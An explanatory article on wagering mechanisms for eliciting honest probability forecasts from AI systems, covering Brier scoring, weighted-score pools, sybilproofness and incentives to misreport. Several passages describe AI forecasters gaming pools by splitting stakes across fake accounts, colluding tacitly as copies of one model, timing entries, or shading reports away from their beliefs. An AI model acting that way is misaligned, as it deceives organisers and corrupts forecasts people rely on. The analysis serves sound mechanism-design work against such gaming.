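# Wagering Mechanisms for Getting Honest Probability Forecasts from AI Systems

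## What a wagering pool asks of a forecaster

A wagering mechanism is a betting pool that collects probability forecasts. Each participant answers a question such as "Will this bill become law by June?" with two numbers. The *report* is the probability it gives to yes. The *stake* is the money it puts into the pool, which is normally the most it can lose. Once the answer is known, the organiser divides the pooled money by a formula published in advance, so that better forecasts earn more. A participant's *payoff* is what it receives minus what it staked. Researchers designed these pools for human forecasters. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) applied them to large language models.

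The organiser wants to learn what each participant believes without paying out of pocket or taking on risk (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2018, *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*). A prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, instead produces a price for the group and tells the organiser rather little about individuals. A trader with little money cannot move the price all the way to its own estimate, and a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. With separate reports, the organiser can discard outliers, give more weight to forecasters with good records, or see how widely opinions vary.

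All of that depends on the reports being honest. A participant can report 0.9 while believing 0.7, and the organiser cannot check what the participant believes. The payout formula therefore has to make honesty the most profitable choice.

### Scoring one forecast

A *proper scoring rule* does this for a single forecaster. It is a formula that turns a report and an outcome into a score, built so that a forecaster gets its highest expected score by reporting its belief. The best known is the Brier score. Write q for the report, and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is then

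1 − (q − x)²

which runs from 0 for a confident mistake to 1 for a confident success. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is 0.7. The table gives its score for three possible reports, with the average in the last column weighted by its own belief. (The numbers here and in the examples below are illustrations worked from published formulas, not findings.)

| Report | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score |
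|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |

A report that is more timid or bolder than the forecaster's belief lowers its expected score. In general, for a belief p and a report q, the expected score is 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². The forecaster controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, so an honest report is optimal. Misreporting lowers the expected score by the square of the gap between report and belief. A forecaster that shades its report by 0.1 loses 0.01 points on average, and one that shades it by 0.02 loses 0.0004. Because the penalty for a small departure is tiny, a modest outside reason to misreport could outweigh it.

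Some sensible-looking scores are not proper. For example, 1 − |q − x| penalises the plain gap between report and outcome instead of its square. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects 0.58 from an honest report and 0.70 from reporting 1, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Other rules, such as the logarithmic score, are also proper, but the Brier score suits a pool because it stays between 0 and 1, which lets the organiser guarantee that no forecaster loses more than its stake. *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) also proved that the Brier score is the only rule under which, of any two reports, the one with the smaller gap to the true probability has the higher expected score.

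### Who pays for the scores

The obvious scheme is to pay each forecaster separately, say one dollar per point, which elicits honest reports but costs money. A participant that knows nothing can report 0.5 and collect 75 cents whatever happens, so a hundred such participants cost the organiser 75 dollars and provide no information. An entry fee of 75 cents would stop this, but a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 would still expect to make 4 cents, which the organiser would pay on average if that belief is right. If the fee were 80 cents, this forecaster would stay away. Somebody therefore has to subsidise informed forecasters if they are to take part and each is paid separately.

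With several forecasters, the organiser doesn't have to pay anything, because the forecasters can pay each other. Suppose A reports 0.7 and B reports 0.4, and the one with the lower Brier score pays the other the difference in dollars. If the event happens, A scores 0.91 and B scores 0.64, so B pays A 27 cents. If it does not, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.84, so A pays B 33 cents. A still has an incentive to be honest. It cannot influence B's score, so it can only maximise its own expected score, which it does by reporting its belief.

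Kilgour and Gerchak extended this to larger groups in 2004 by paying each member its own score minus the average score of the others, but everyone had to risk the same amount. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) introduced weighted-score wagering, which lets each participant choose its stake.

If both reports in the example are honest, though, A and B each expect to gain 9 cents from the bet, and they cannot both be right. If A considered why B was willing to bet against it, A might take B's report as evidence and move towards it, and B might do the same. The no-trade theorem in economics extends this reasoning: rational, risk-neutral participants who start from the same prior beliefs, and who know this about one another, will not make a zero-sum bet at all.

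Most of the theory avoids the problem by assuming *fixed beliefs*, meaning that forecasters would not change their minds on seeing others' reports. Chen, Devanur and colleagues (2014), in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, defended the assumption by arguing that people on real trading platforms disagree all the time. Their example was an advertising exchange where companies' machine-learning programs bet, within milliseconds, on whether a user will respond to an ad. The assumption looks reasonable there because the programs have no time to study each other, but it looks weaker for language models that can read one another's reports and reconsider before the pool closes.

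### The tests a pool should pass

A pool is *incentive compatible* if each forecaster maximises its expected payoff by reporting its belief, whatever the others report and stake. The strict version requires every other report to give a lower expected payoff, while the weak version allows ties. The difference matters because a pool that returns every stake to its owner is weakly incentive compatible and passes all the other tests below, yet gives forecasters no reason to think about the question.

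A wagering mechanism is *budget balanced* if its payoffs sum to zero in every outcome. Some designs meet only a weaker standard, under which the organiser may keep a profit but never loses money.

A pool is *individually rational* if a forecaster can always take part without expecting a loss, judged by its own beliefs. The pool with A and B meets this condition because, given A's beliefs, no report has a higher expected score than A's honest one, so A never expects to score lower than B if it reports honestly. A forecaster can still lose, and in a budget-balanced pool someone can win only if someone else loses.

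A wagering mechanism is *sybilproof* if a forecaster gains nothing by taking part through several accounts. The term comes from "Sybil attack", computer scientists' name for one participant posing as many. The literature has two versions of the requirement. Lambert and colleagues (2008) required that accounts with the same report can split, merge or shift their stakes without changing their total payoff, or anyone else's, in any outcome. Chen, Devanur and colleagues required only that extra accounts not raise the expected payoff, but their definition also covers accounts that submit different reports. A designer should check which version a theorem uses, since an operator with many accounts can submit a different report from each.

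Finally, a pool is *arbitrage-free* if nobody can guarantee themselves a profit whatever the outcome. A group has an arbitrage if its members can coordinate their reports so that, in every outcome, their total payout is higher than if they had all reported honestly. In both cases, the pool pays out money that doesn't depend on knowing the answer.

All five assume *risk neutrality*, meaning that a forecaster cares about its average payoff and not about how widely the payoff swings. Without this assumption, even the Brier score doesn't work perfectly. The forecaster with a belief of 0.7 gets either 0.91 or 0.51 if it is honest, and a guaranteed 0.75 if it reports 0.5, so a cautious one may report something closer to 0.5. The usual defence is that the stakes are small. Lambert and colleagues cite a 1977 study by Ali of racetrack bettors, who typically bet small amounts and were roughly risk-neutral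 about them. That evidence concerns people, whereas an AI forecaster's attitude to risk depends on how its developer trained it and what its operator rewards, and the organiser may know neither.

### What an ordinary bet leaves out

The most familiar self-financing pool is the racetrack's pari-mutuel pool, which dates from 1867. Bettors put money on an outcome, and those who backed the winner share all the stakes in proportion to their bets. Racetracks first deduct a commission, which the example here leaves out.

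Suppose bettors have staked 600 dollars on yes and 400 on no. Each dollar on yes returns 1,000/600, or about 1.67 dollars, if yes wins, and each dollar on no returns 2.50 if no wins. A newcomer with a small stake expects to do better by betting on yes only if its probability for yes is above 0.6, the share of the money already there. Newcomers with probabilities of 0.61 and 0.99 therefore both bet on yes. A newcomer whose probability is 0.55 bets on no, even though it thinks yes is more likely, because it expects a dollar on no to return 1.125 dollars on average and a dollar on yes only about 0.92.

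So the organiser learns only whether each bettor's belief is above or below 0.6. Even that requires bettors to know the final totals, which nobody knows while the pool is open. Lambert and colleagues showed in their 2014 article that rescaling the payoffs removes this requirement, so that each bettor does best to back whichever outcome it thinks more likely, regardless of what others do. But someone who puts the chance at 60% still places the same bet as someone who puts it at 90%. The organiser can't infer confidence from the size of a bet either, because a large bet may come from a bettor who is merely rich.

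Bettors also have a problem when they all agree. If they all think "yes" is nearly certain and bet on it, the pool contains only their own stakes, so they earn nothing for being right.

### Three moves that AI forecasters can make cheaply

Independent companies run AI models with different tools and private data, and whoever combines their forecasts cannot see that data. If the combiner gives more weight to models that claim more confidence, the companies have a reason to exaggerate that confidence, as Luo and colleagues point out. A wagering pool discourages this by making forecasters put a stake behind their forecasts. But existing pool designs date from a time when participants were mostly people, and AI forecasters can more easily exploit them by splitting a stake across accounts, colluding, or choosing when to enter.

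Splitting requires extra accounts, and for software these cost almost nothing. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that an operator can duplicate an AI agent at near-zero marginal cost, and that the checks some networks use to confirm that an account belongs to a unique human, such as biometric proofs, do not carry over to agents. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) states that identities are free to generate on decentralised platforms. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had over 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could establish only around 17,000 people behind them, or almost 90 agents per person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats the 17,000 figure as some evidence of fabricated identities. Many of those people may have had innocent reasons, but anyone running a pool that rewards extra accounts should expect to get them.

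Copies do harm even when nobody profits from them. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a language-model agent report on synthetic documents, then combined the reports as if each were independent evidence. The combined estimate's range contained the truth 94% of the time with one report from one source, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports from that source, because the calculation counted each repeat as new evidence. Checking the reports for similarity helped little. When Bara changed the true number of sources fourfold, the count from a tool for grouping duplicates hardly changed, though it changed a lot when the reports presented the evidence differently. A sybilproof payout rule removes the financial reason to make copies, but the organiser still doesn't know how many independent opinions it has bought.

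Copies of one model may be able to collude without communicating. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, and measured how often two respondents chose the same option. On their index, random choice would score roughly 1. When told only to pick an answer, people in Amsterdam scored 1.12, Llama models 2.02 and Qwen models 1.77. When told to match an unseen partner, people in Amsterdam scored 1.85, Llama models 2.24 and Qwen models 1.92. Models from a single family matched each other better than a mixed group did, and a mixed group did worse than people on the Nottingham questions when matching was the aim. This evidence is only suggestive, because choosing the same item from a list is much easier than settling on a profitable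 joint false report. Still, forbidding messages between accounts may not be enough to keep their reports independent.

Timing matters wherever participants can see the state of the pool before it closes. Racetracks already have this problem. Daily Racing Form explains that betting programs wait as long as possible to compare nearly final prices with their own estimates. *NYRA to implement new guardrails for CAW activity* (McKenna, 2026) announced that computer-assisted betting, which the New York Racing Association defines as anything faster than six bets a second, would have to stop in the last minute or two before a race. Some of the largest computer bettors left. The rest now send most of their bets just before the cutoff, according to Daily Racing Form's *Price volatility down due to NYRA's CAW measures* (2026). None of the five tests covers this behaviour. The theorems behind them mostly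 assume that everyone submits at the same moment, so a pool can pass every test and still give its best-informed forecasters a reason to wait.

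## Paying forecasters by weighted score

Weighted-score wagering pays each forecaster according to how far its score is above or below the pool's average. The average counts each score in proportion to the stake behind it, so two dollars pull it twice as hard as one. The payoff is

stake × (own score − stake-weighted average score)

The mechanism can use any proper scoring rule with values between 0 and 1. Lambert and colleagues stated it in this general form in 2008, and their 2014 article focused on the version that uses the Brier score.

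Suppose A reports 0.9 and stakes 1 dollar, B reports 0.6 and stakes 1, and C reports 0.3 and stakes 2. If the event happens, they score 0.99, 0.84 and 0.51. C's score counts twice because C staked twice as much, so the average is (0.99 + 0.84 + 2 × 0.51) ÷ 4 = 0.7125. A's score is 0.2775 above the average. C's is 0.2025 below it, and C's stake doubles that shortfall to 0.405.

| Forecaster | Report | Stake | Payoff if yes | Payoff if no |
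|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | +0.2775 | −0.4725 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | +0.1275 | −0.0225 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | −0.4050 | +0.4950 |

Each payoff column sums to zero, so the pool is budget balanced. This holds for any reports and any scoring rule, because stake-weighted differences from a stake-weighted average always cancel.

The same payoffs result from a set of bets between pairs of forecasters. In each bet, the forecaster with the lower score pays the other the difference between their scores, multiplied by both stakes and divided by the total staked by all forecasters. If the event happens, C pays A 24 cents and B 16.5 cents, and B pays A 3.75 cents. Lambert and colleagues used this breakdown to show who gains on average. With the Brier score, the forecaster in each pair whose report is nearer the true probability gains. If the true probability were 0.75, A and B would on average break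 even against each other, since both reports are 0.15 away from it, and both would profit from C.

### Why an honest report is optimal

A forecaster's own score appears twice in the formula. It appears once by itself and once inside the average, where a good score raises the standard that the forecaster has to beat. Collecting the two terms gives

payoff = stake × (1 − stake ÷ total staked) × own score − (a term that depends on the other forecasters' scores)

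A's payment multiplies its own score by 1 × (1 − 1/4) = 0.75. A's report cannot change this multiplier, which depends only on stakes, or anyone else's score. A can therefore only maximise its own expected score, and under a proper scoring rule it does so by reporting its belief, even if B and C are lying.

The same multiplier determines how much a forecaster loses by misreporting. If A believes 0.9 and reports 0.8, its expected score falls by 0.01 and its expected payoff by 0.75 cents. The penalty is very small relative to the stake for a forecaster that dominates the pool. With 9 dollars in a pool of 10, the multiplier is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, so the same misreport costs 0.9 cents, or a tenth of a percent of the stake. With 9 dollars in a pool of 1,000, it costs 8.9 cents. The dominant forecaster still does best by reporting honestly, but it loses little by being careless because most of the pool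 is its own money.

The proof assumes that the forecaster's stake is already fixed when it chooses its report, and that the total staked gives no information about the outcome. Either assumption can fail in practice.

### From the racetrack to the formula

Lambert and colleagues arrived at the formula by modifying the pari-mutuel pool. They multiplied every gain and loss by the fraction of the pool that backed the winning outcome, so that bettors don't have to guess the final totals.

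In the earlier pool, with 600 dollars on yes and 400 on no, a dollar bet on yes ordinarily gains 67 cents if yes wins and is lost if no wins. After the repair, it gains 0.67 × 0.6, or 40 cents, if yes wins and loses 1 × 0.4, also 40 cents, if no wins. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, the bet is worth taking whenever the bettor thinks yes is more likely than no. The best side to back therefore no longer depends on how the money is split, although the amount at risk still does.

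The repaired payoff equals the bettor's stake times the difference between their result (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the fraction of the money bet on the correct outcome. The payoff therefore compares each bettor's result with the stake-weighted average result. Weighted-score wagering replaces the 1-or-0 result with a proper score, so that bettors also reveal how confident they are.

After the repair, less money changes hands. In the ordinary pool the losers pay 400 dollars if yes wins and 600 if no wins, but after the repair they pay 240 either way. Replacing all-or-nothing results with scores usually reduces the amount further, because uncertain forecasters' scores are closer together than 0 and 1.

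### Why there is no other formula

A designer who dislikes some feature of weighted scores will naturally look for a different rule. In 2008 Lambert and colleagues proved that the search is hopeless unless the designer gives up at least one of five properties:

- Budget balance.
- Anonymity: payoffs depend on reports and stakes, and not on who submitted them.
- Truthfulness, meaning strict incentive compatibility.
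- Normality: if one forecaster changes its report and its expected payoff rises, nobody else's expected payoff rises too.
- Sybilproofness, in the version that covers accounts with identical reports.

If payoffs also vary smoothly with the reports, only weighted-score rules have all five properties. The designer can then choose only the scoring rule, which may depend on the total staked.

The proof that every payoff is a sum of separate terms, one for each report, starts with two forecasters, I and J, and calculates everybody's expected payoff using I's belief. When I reports that belief, truthfulness implies that I's own expected payoff is at its maximum, and normality implies that everyone else's is at its minimum. A tiny change in I's report therefore has no first-order effect on anybody's expected payoff, whatever J reports. This means that any interaction between the two reports must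 average zero under I's belief and, by the same reasoning, under J's. The interaction takes one value if the event happens and another if it doesn't. Two such values can average zero under two different probabilities only if both are zero, so the reports do not interact.

When everyone stakes the same amount, anonymity and budget balance then require that each forecaster receive its own score minus the average score of the others, up to scale. Kilgour and Gerchak had already proposed this rule. Sybilproofness extends it to unequal stakes, because a forecaster who stakes 2 dollars must receive the same total as two forecasters who stake 1 dollar each and make the same report. Dividing every stake into tiny equal units, applying the equal-stakes rule to each unit and adding up the results for each forecaster produces the stake-weighted average.

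In the 2014 article, Lambert and colleagues proved a stronger version of this result by requiring more than truthfulness. A forecaster's expected share of the pool must rise whenever its report moves closer to the true probability, and fall whenever someone else's does. Multiplying all stakes by the same number must also leave the shares unchanged. Under these conditions, the scoring rule has to be the Brier score, and the designer can choose only a constant between 0 and 1 that multiplies every gain and loss. Lambert and colleagues recommend 1, because with any lower value a fixed part of each stake is never at risk.

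Normality is the easiest of the five to question. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) notes that with two forecasters, budget balance already implies it, since whatever one gains the other loses. In a larger group it is an additional restriction, and it is not obvious why an organiser who wants honest reports should insist on it. Lambert and colleagues described a truthful, budget-balanced mechanism without it. The mechanism divides the group in half in every possible way and uses one half's reports to tune the scoring rule for the other half, so that scores differ most in the range where forecasts cluster. It is not sybilproof either. Some designs that prevent arbitrage also give up normality, as Luo and colleagues point out.

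The theorem also limits a forecaster's profit to the size of the stake under any rule with the five properties. A racetrack bettor, by contrast, may make twenty times the stake by backing a horse few others bet on. The only forecaster to foresee an upset will therefore earn less from weighted scores than from almost any ordinary betting market.

### Why most of the stake comes back

A forecaster can lose a whole dollar under this formula only if it is certain and wrong, everyone else is certain and right, and its dollar is a negligible part of the pool. A forecaster that reports anything other than 0 or 1 always gets some of its stake back. In the example, the worst result is A's loss of 47 cents on the dollar. Only 10% of the money changes hands if the event happens, and 12% if it doesn't. If the three forecasters had reported 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, those figures would have been about 3% and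 4%.

In *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, Chen and colleagues simulated pools of 2 to 50 forecasters, with 1,000 random events for each size and setting. In the setting where forecasts drew closer together as the group grew, the fraction of money changing hands under weighted scores fell towards zero. AI forecasters that read the same news and have similar training may well cluster like this. An operator would then earn little from extra research. Removing an error of 5 percentage points raises the expected Brier score by 0.0025, which is worth at most 25 cents on a 100-dollar stake and may not cover the cost of the computation.

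Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017), in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering*, described the problem as one of missed trades, in which forecasters keep a good deal of money unbet even when they disagree enough that both sides would find a further bet attractive. They also proved that part of this waste is unavoidable. If a pool is even weakly incentive compatible, uses no randomness, never costs the organiser money, and never asks forecasters to accept an expected loss, it will sometimes leave attractive bets unmade.

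Choosing the scoring rule at random can put more money at risk. Lambert and colleagues suggested flipping a coin after the reports are in. The organiser uses the Brier score on heads and, on tails, a coarse score that gives 1 to reports on the correct side of one half and 0 to the rest. If the event happened and the coin came up tails, C would lose 1 dollar instead of 40.5 cents. Forecasters still maximise their expected payout only by reporting honestly, because a lie never raises their expected coarse score and always lowers their expected Brier score.

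Chen and colleagues turned the pool into a lottery. Each forecaster receives tickets in proportion to the money that weighted scoring would have returned to it, and one ticket wins the whole pool. Average payoffs stay the same, and in their simulations more than 80% of the money changed hands. But each payoff now depends more on luck. If the event happens, A has the best forecast and the best return per dollar, yet it holds only 32% of the tickets and so loses its whole stake 68% of the time. A cautious forecaster that enters such a lottery should still be honest, since its forecast affects only its chance of winning the single prize, but it may prefer not to enter.

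Losses that are small relative to the stake can also undermine honesty. Suppose A believes the probability is 0.9 and can deposit several dollars but cannot afford to lose more than one. A report of 0.9 can lose at most 81 cents per dollar staked, so A can safely stake 1.23 dollars. A report of 0.7 can lose at most 49 cents per dollar, so understating its confidence lets A safely stake 2.04 dollars. Against B and C, A expects to make 23.6 cents from the honest report with the smaller stake and 27.9 cents from the false report with the larger one.

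This is consistent with the proof, which shows only that honesty is best for a given stake. Lambert and colleagues assume that forecasters fix their stakes before they choose their reports, as do Chen and colleagues in their work on arbitrage. An organiser can make that assumption true by collecting stakes before it publishes the question. If the organiser accepts the stake and the report together, an operator that manages its risk carefully has a reason to shade its forecasts towards 0.5.

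### When the total staked carries information

The proof also needs the fixed-beliefs assumption. A forecaster's score is multiplied by a number that depends on the total staked, which it usually doesn't know when it submits its report. This uncertainty gives it no reason to misreport if it thinks the others' stakes are unrelated to the outcome. But if some of the others have information about the event and stake more when it is likely, the forecaster's score will count for more if the event happens than if it doesn't. The forecaster should then report a higher probability than it believes.

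Here is a made-up case. A forecaster stakes 1 dollar and believes the probability is 0.5. The others will have staked 3 dollars in total if the event happens and 1 dollar if it doesn't. Its score is therefore multiplied by 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 if the event happens and by 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 if it doesn't. The best report weights each outcome by its multiplier:

(0.5 × 0.75) ÷ (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

The organiser receives a report of 0.6 from a forecaster that still believes 0.5. Misreporting earns only 0.6 cents more on average, so a forecaster might not bother, but software that searches for the most profitable report would find this one. Suppose instead that the others stake 300 dollars if the event happens and 100 if it doesn't. The ratio of their stakes is the same as before, but the multipliers become 0.997 and 0.990, and the best report is about 0.502. The distortion nearly disappears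 because the forecaster's stake is now a small part of the pool.

Keeping reports secret until the pool closes does not solve this, since the forecaster in the example never saw anyone's report or stake and only had to know how the others tend to behave.

Lambert and colleagues worked out the general case for forecasters who are the opposite of stubborn. These forecasters start from a *common prior*, meaning the same initial probabilities for everything that might happen, and differ only in the private information each then receives. Each knows how the others' information could affect their stakes and reports. In equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, each forecaster reports

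belief − covariance of its share with the outcome ÷ (1 − its expected share)

A forecaster's *share* is its stake divided by the total staked. The covariance is positive if, given what the forecaster knows, the share tends to be larger when the event happens, and negative if the share tends to be larger when it doesn't. In the made-up case, the share is 1/4 if the event happens and 1/2 if it doesn't. The covariance is −0.0625 and the expected share is 0.375, which gives 0.5 + 0.0625 ÷ 0.625 = 0.6, as before.

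The article then shows that the distortion is at most the expected share divided by one minus the expected share. If every stake lies between a fixed minimum and maximum, each share shrinks as more participants join, so the distortion shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of participants. This holds whatever private information the forecasters have.

In the paper's example, three participants can each stake between 1 and 10 dollars on an event with a prior probability of one half. The first knows nothing and bets 1 dollar for fun. The second sometimes learns that the event will not happen and then bets 10; otherwise it stays out. The third knows the answer and bets 10. A large pool is therefore a sign that the event won't happen, so the first participant lowers its report from 0.5 to 42/85, or about 0.494. The paper describes this effect as small enough to ignore for most practical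 purposes. But it is small largely because the first participant's stake is only 1/11 or 1/21 of the pool, depending on whether the second bets. If the first had to stake 10 dollars like the others, the same calculation would give a report of about 0.46.

The distortion disappears when stakes don't depend on what forecasters have learned about the question. In a second example from the same article, some participants always have better information than others and always stake more, but their stakes don't depend on what that information is, and everyone reports honestly in equilibrium. Pennock, Syrgkanis and Vaughan found something similar in *Bounded Rationality in Wagering Mechanisms* for pools in which everyone who enters stakes one dollar. An honest report is optimal in these pools if the decision to enter doesn't depend on which way a forecaster's information points.

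### Whether sophisticated forecasters would bet at all

For forecasters who reason this carefully, the no-trade theorem is a bigger problem than a slightly shaded report. Based on their own beliefs, A, B and C expect to make a total of 49.5 cents from the example pool, even though its payoffs sum to zero. Pennock and colleagues call this an inherent contradiction in the fixed-beliefs assumption. They think the assumption might hold for a single isolated bet, but in a repeated game at least one player should soon notice that its results fall short of its expectations.

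They also reject the opposite extreme, in which nobody ever bets, because people do bet. Their model lies in between. A level-0 forecaster takes its own belief at face value. A level-1 forecaster assumes that everyone else is at level 0 and asks whether it can beat them. A level-2 forecaster assumes that everyone else is at level 1, and so on. Each thinks it is a step ahead of the rest, and this overconfidence keeps some of them betting. As the level rises, the less informed forecasters drop out. In pools where entry doesn't depend on the direction of a forecaster's information, participation eventually falls to zero.

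They could also compare scoring rules for one symmetric information structure. Among the rules that kept entry unbiased, those that attracted the most participants gave them the weakest incentive to be honest. A rule that rewards good and bad forecasts almost equally deters fewer of the forecasters who expect to do badly.

Lambert and colleagues avoided the problem by assuming that participants enjoy betting and will pay to do it. That is reasonable for people at a racetrack, but the operator of an AI forecaster presumably wants to make money. If the forecasters are good at judging when they are at a disadvantage, the organiser will have to contribute money.

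The same article suggests two ways to do this. The organiser can add a fixed sum to the pool for the participants to share, though a large sum will also attract people who know nothing. Or the organiser can enter as a forecaster, with its own report and stake. Participants then profit from the organiser on average only if their reports are closer to the true probability than the organiser's, and the organiser can never lose more than its stake. The second option looks better suited to AI forecasters, because it doesn't pay an operator for repeating what the organiser already thinks.

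### A pool with a few large AI participants

The reassuring result about large pools depends on each participant's share of the money rather than on the number of participants. It does not apply to a company that supplies half the money, even if a hundred small accounts supply the rest.

The formula for the best report shows how well a limit on shares would protect against distortion. Distortion is greatest when a forecaster's share is close to zero under one outcome and at the limit under the other. The middle column below gives the distortion in this case, calculated from the formula for the belief that makes it largest. The last column gives the looser general bound from Lambert and colleagues.

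| Largest share allowed | Largest possible distortion | General bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 10% | 2.6 points | 11.1 points |
| 25% | 7.2 points | 33.3 points |
| 50% | 17.2 points | 100 points |

The distortion would be smaller than this in most pools, since total stakes rarely vary so much with the outcome. Still, a 10% limit keeps the distortion too small for most users of a forecast to notice, and a pool of four equal companies has no such guarantee. The limit has to apply to operators rather than accounts, because under this formula an operator loses nothing by splitting its stake across several accounts that submit the same report.

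AI forecasters may also come closer than people do to the common-prior case. Luo and colleagues use a common prior to model copies of one base model that receive different documents about the same question. The copies start from the same probabilities, and each could predict fairly well how another would respond to a given piece of evidence. Suppose the copies stake more when they find strong evidence, and strong evidence is easier to find for the event than against it. The total staked will then rise with the probability of the event, and copies that understand this have a reason to report probabilities that are too high.

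Collecting stakes before publishing the question removes the distortion, because forecasters cannot adjust their stakes to what they know about that question. It also removes the incentive to understate confidence in order to bet more. However, the organiser can no longer use the stakes to infer who is well informed about the question.

Another option is to show forecasters the question, collect their stakes, and announce the total before accepting any reports. Each forecaster then knows the number that will multiply its score, so it does best by reporting what it believes at that point. But that belief will already reflect what the total suggests about everyone else's information, which makes the reports less independent. A large participant might also choose its stake to mislead the others.

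According to Lambert and colleagues, every non-trivial wagering mechanism has some distortion. They attribute it to budget balance, which makes the effect of one forecaster's report depend on how much the others have staked. Luo and colleagues accept that the organiser may make a loss and compare each forecaster with a leave-one-out baseline, so the total staked no longer affects how much a forecaster's own score counts.

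## Stopping gains from splitting a stake across accounts

An operator with 100 dollars can put it all behind one report or spread it over a hundred accounts. Under weighted scoring, the operator provably earns the same amount either way. However, researchers have defined sybilproofness in several ways, and a pool can meet one definition but fail another.

### Three definitions

Of the two versions introduced earlier, the one from Lambert and colleagues (2008) is narrower but stricter. It covers only accounts with the same report, and requires that dividing the stake differently among them change nobody's total payoff in any outcome. The version from Chen and colleagues (2014) also covers accounts with different reports, but requires only that splitting bring no expected gain.

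*An Axiomatic View of the Parimutuel Consensus Wagering Mechanism* (Freeman and Pennock, 2018) describes each forecaster's position as a number of contracts and their cost. Each contract is a bet for or against the event and pays a dollar if it wins. Sybilproofness requires that accounts with the same report get the same total contracts at the same total cost, however they divide their money. This is in substance the 2008 definition. The paper's pari-mutuel design meets it even though forecasters can sometimes profit from a false report, so sybilproofness does not guarantee honest reporting.

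The same-report definitions miss gains from splitting a stake across slightly different reports. Suppose that, to neutralise copies, the organiser of a pool merges all accounts with identical reports and then gives every distinct report equal weight, regardless of stake. Two accounts reporting 0.7 together earn what one would, so the pool satisfies the definitions. But an operator that reports 0.700 from one account and 0.701 from the other gets twice the weight it would get from a single report.

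A pool can also pass the 2014 test and fail the 2008 one. Chen and colleagues proved that their test holds for a family of pools that compare each forecaster with an average of the others' reports rather than of their scores. In the simplest Brier version, if others stake 9 dollars, a forecaster that splits 1 dollar evenly between two accounts lowers its expected gain by about 5%, because each account pulls the average the other is compared with towards its own report. Two forecasters that agree would therefore earn more by merging into one account, and the organiser would receive one report fewer.

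### Why splitting gains nothing under weighted scores

Suppose an operator's accounts stake w dollars between them in a pool of M dollars. Adding up their payoffs gives

total payoff = (1 − w/M) × (sum of stake × score over its own accounts) − (w/M) × (sum of stake × score over everyone else's)

The operator's reports affect only the first sum, and each report affects only one term in it. Under a proper scoring rule, each term has its highest expected value when that account reports the operator's belief. All the accounts then have the same score, so the first sum is w times that score, as it would be with one account. The total is therefore the same as with one account, whatever the outcome. The pool's average score is also unchanged, so nobody else's payoff changes, and the rule meets all three definitions.

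In the earlier example, C staked 2 dollars on a report of 0.3. If C splits that stake between two 1-dollar accounts that both report 0.3, it still loses 40.5 cents if the event happens and gains 49.5 cents if it doesn't. If one account reported 0.2 and the other 0.4, C would lose 41.5 cents or gain 48.5 cents. Spreading the reports costs C a cent either way because the Brier score squares errors, so the worse report loses more than the better one saves.

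The proof assumes that all the accounts belong to one owner with one belief, so it doesn't cover coordination between owners with different beliefs. It also assumes that the total stake is fixed and that nothing else in the pool depends on the number of accounts.

### When everyone must risk the same amount

Kilgour and Gerchak's 2004 rule, from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, pays each forecaster its own score minus the average score of the others. Lambert and colleagues object in their 2014 article that it encourages forecasters to use pseudonyms.

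Suppose a forecaster faces nine others and expects to score D points above their average. With one account, it expects to earn D. If it opens a second account and submits the same report, each account faces ten others, including its own copy. Each account's expected advantage falls to 0.9D, so the two together expect to earn 1.8D. Ten accounts would expect to earn 5D, and the expected total can't exceed 9D however many accounts the forecaster opens.

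The second account also makes any loss 1.8 times as large, so opening it amounts to placing a bigger bet. In a weighted-score pool, a forecaster can bet more by raising its stake and gains nothing by using two accounts. Under the equal-stake rule, it can bet more only by opening another account.

When all stakes are equal, weighted scoring pays (n − 1)/n times what Kilgour and Gerchak's rule pays, where n is the number of accounts. Lambert and colleagues say that sybilproofness requires this factor. Suppose each of ten forecasters replaces a 1-dollar account with two 50-cent accounts, and payments scale with the stake. Under Kilgour and Gerchak's rule, our forecaster's expected payment falls from D to 18/19 of D, because each account is now compared with nineteen others, one of which belongs to the same forecaster. With the factor included, the forecaster expects 0.9D before and after the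 split.

### Limits on the stake per account

A cap on each account's stake lets operators gain from splitting again, because they can bet more by opening more accounts. Suppose other participants have staked $90 in total and no account may stake more than $10. An operator with one account can hold 10% of the pool. With five accounts it can hold 36%, and its expected gain is 3.6 times as large. A cap meant to keep any one participant from dominating the pool therefore fails unless the organiser knows which accounts belong to the same operator. Splitting a stake also reduces a charge that rises with the square of each account's stake.

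SignalNet's *Scoring v2*, a note from a small forecasting project that pays in tokens, describes how users could earn more under the project's rules by opening extra accounts. In its hypothetical example, a user who stakes the maximum of 2,000 tokens earns 40, and adding nine accounts with identical predictions raises the reward to 400. The project responded by cutting rewards for any forecast that correlates too closely with someone else's. At a correlation of 95%, the forecaster keeps 5% of its reward, and an exact copy earns nothing.

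That is a poor remedy for a probability pool. Well-informed forecasters should often agree, and a penalty for agreeing gives them a reason to report something other than their beliefs. The published formula also treats both members of a matching pair alike, so it would eliminate the original's reward too. The worked example, however, pays the original in full.

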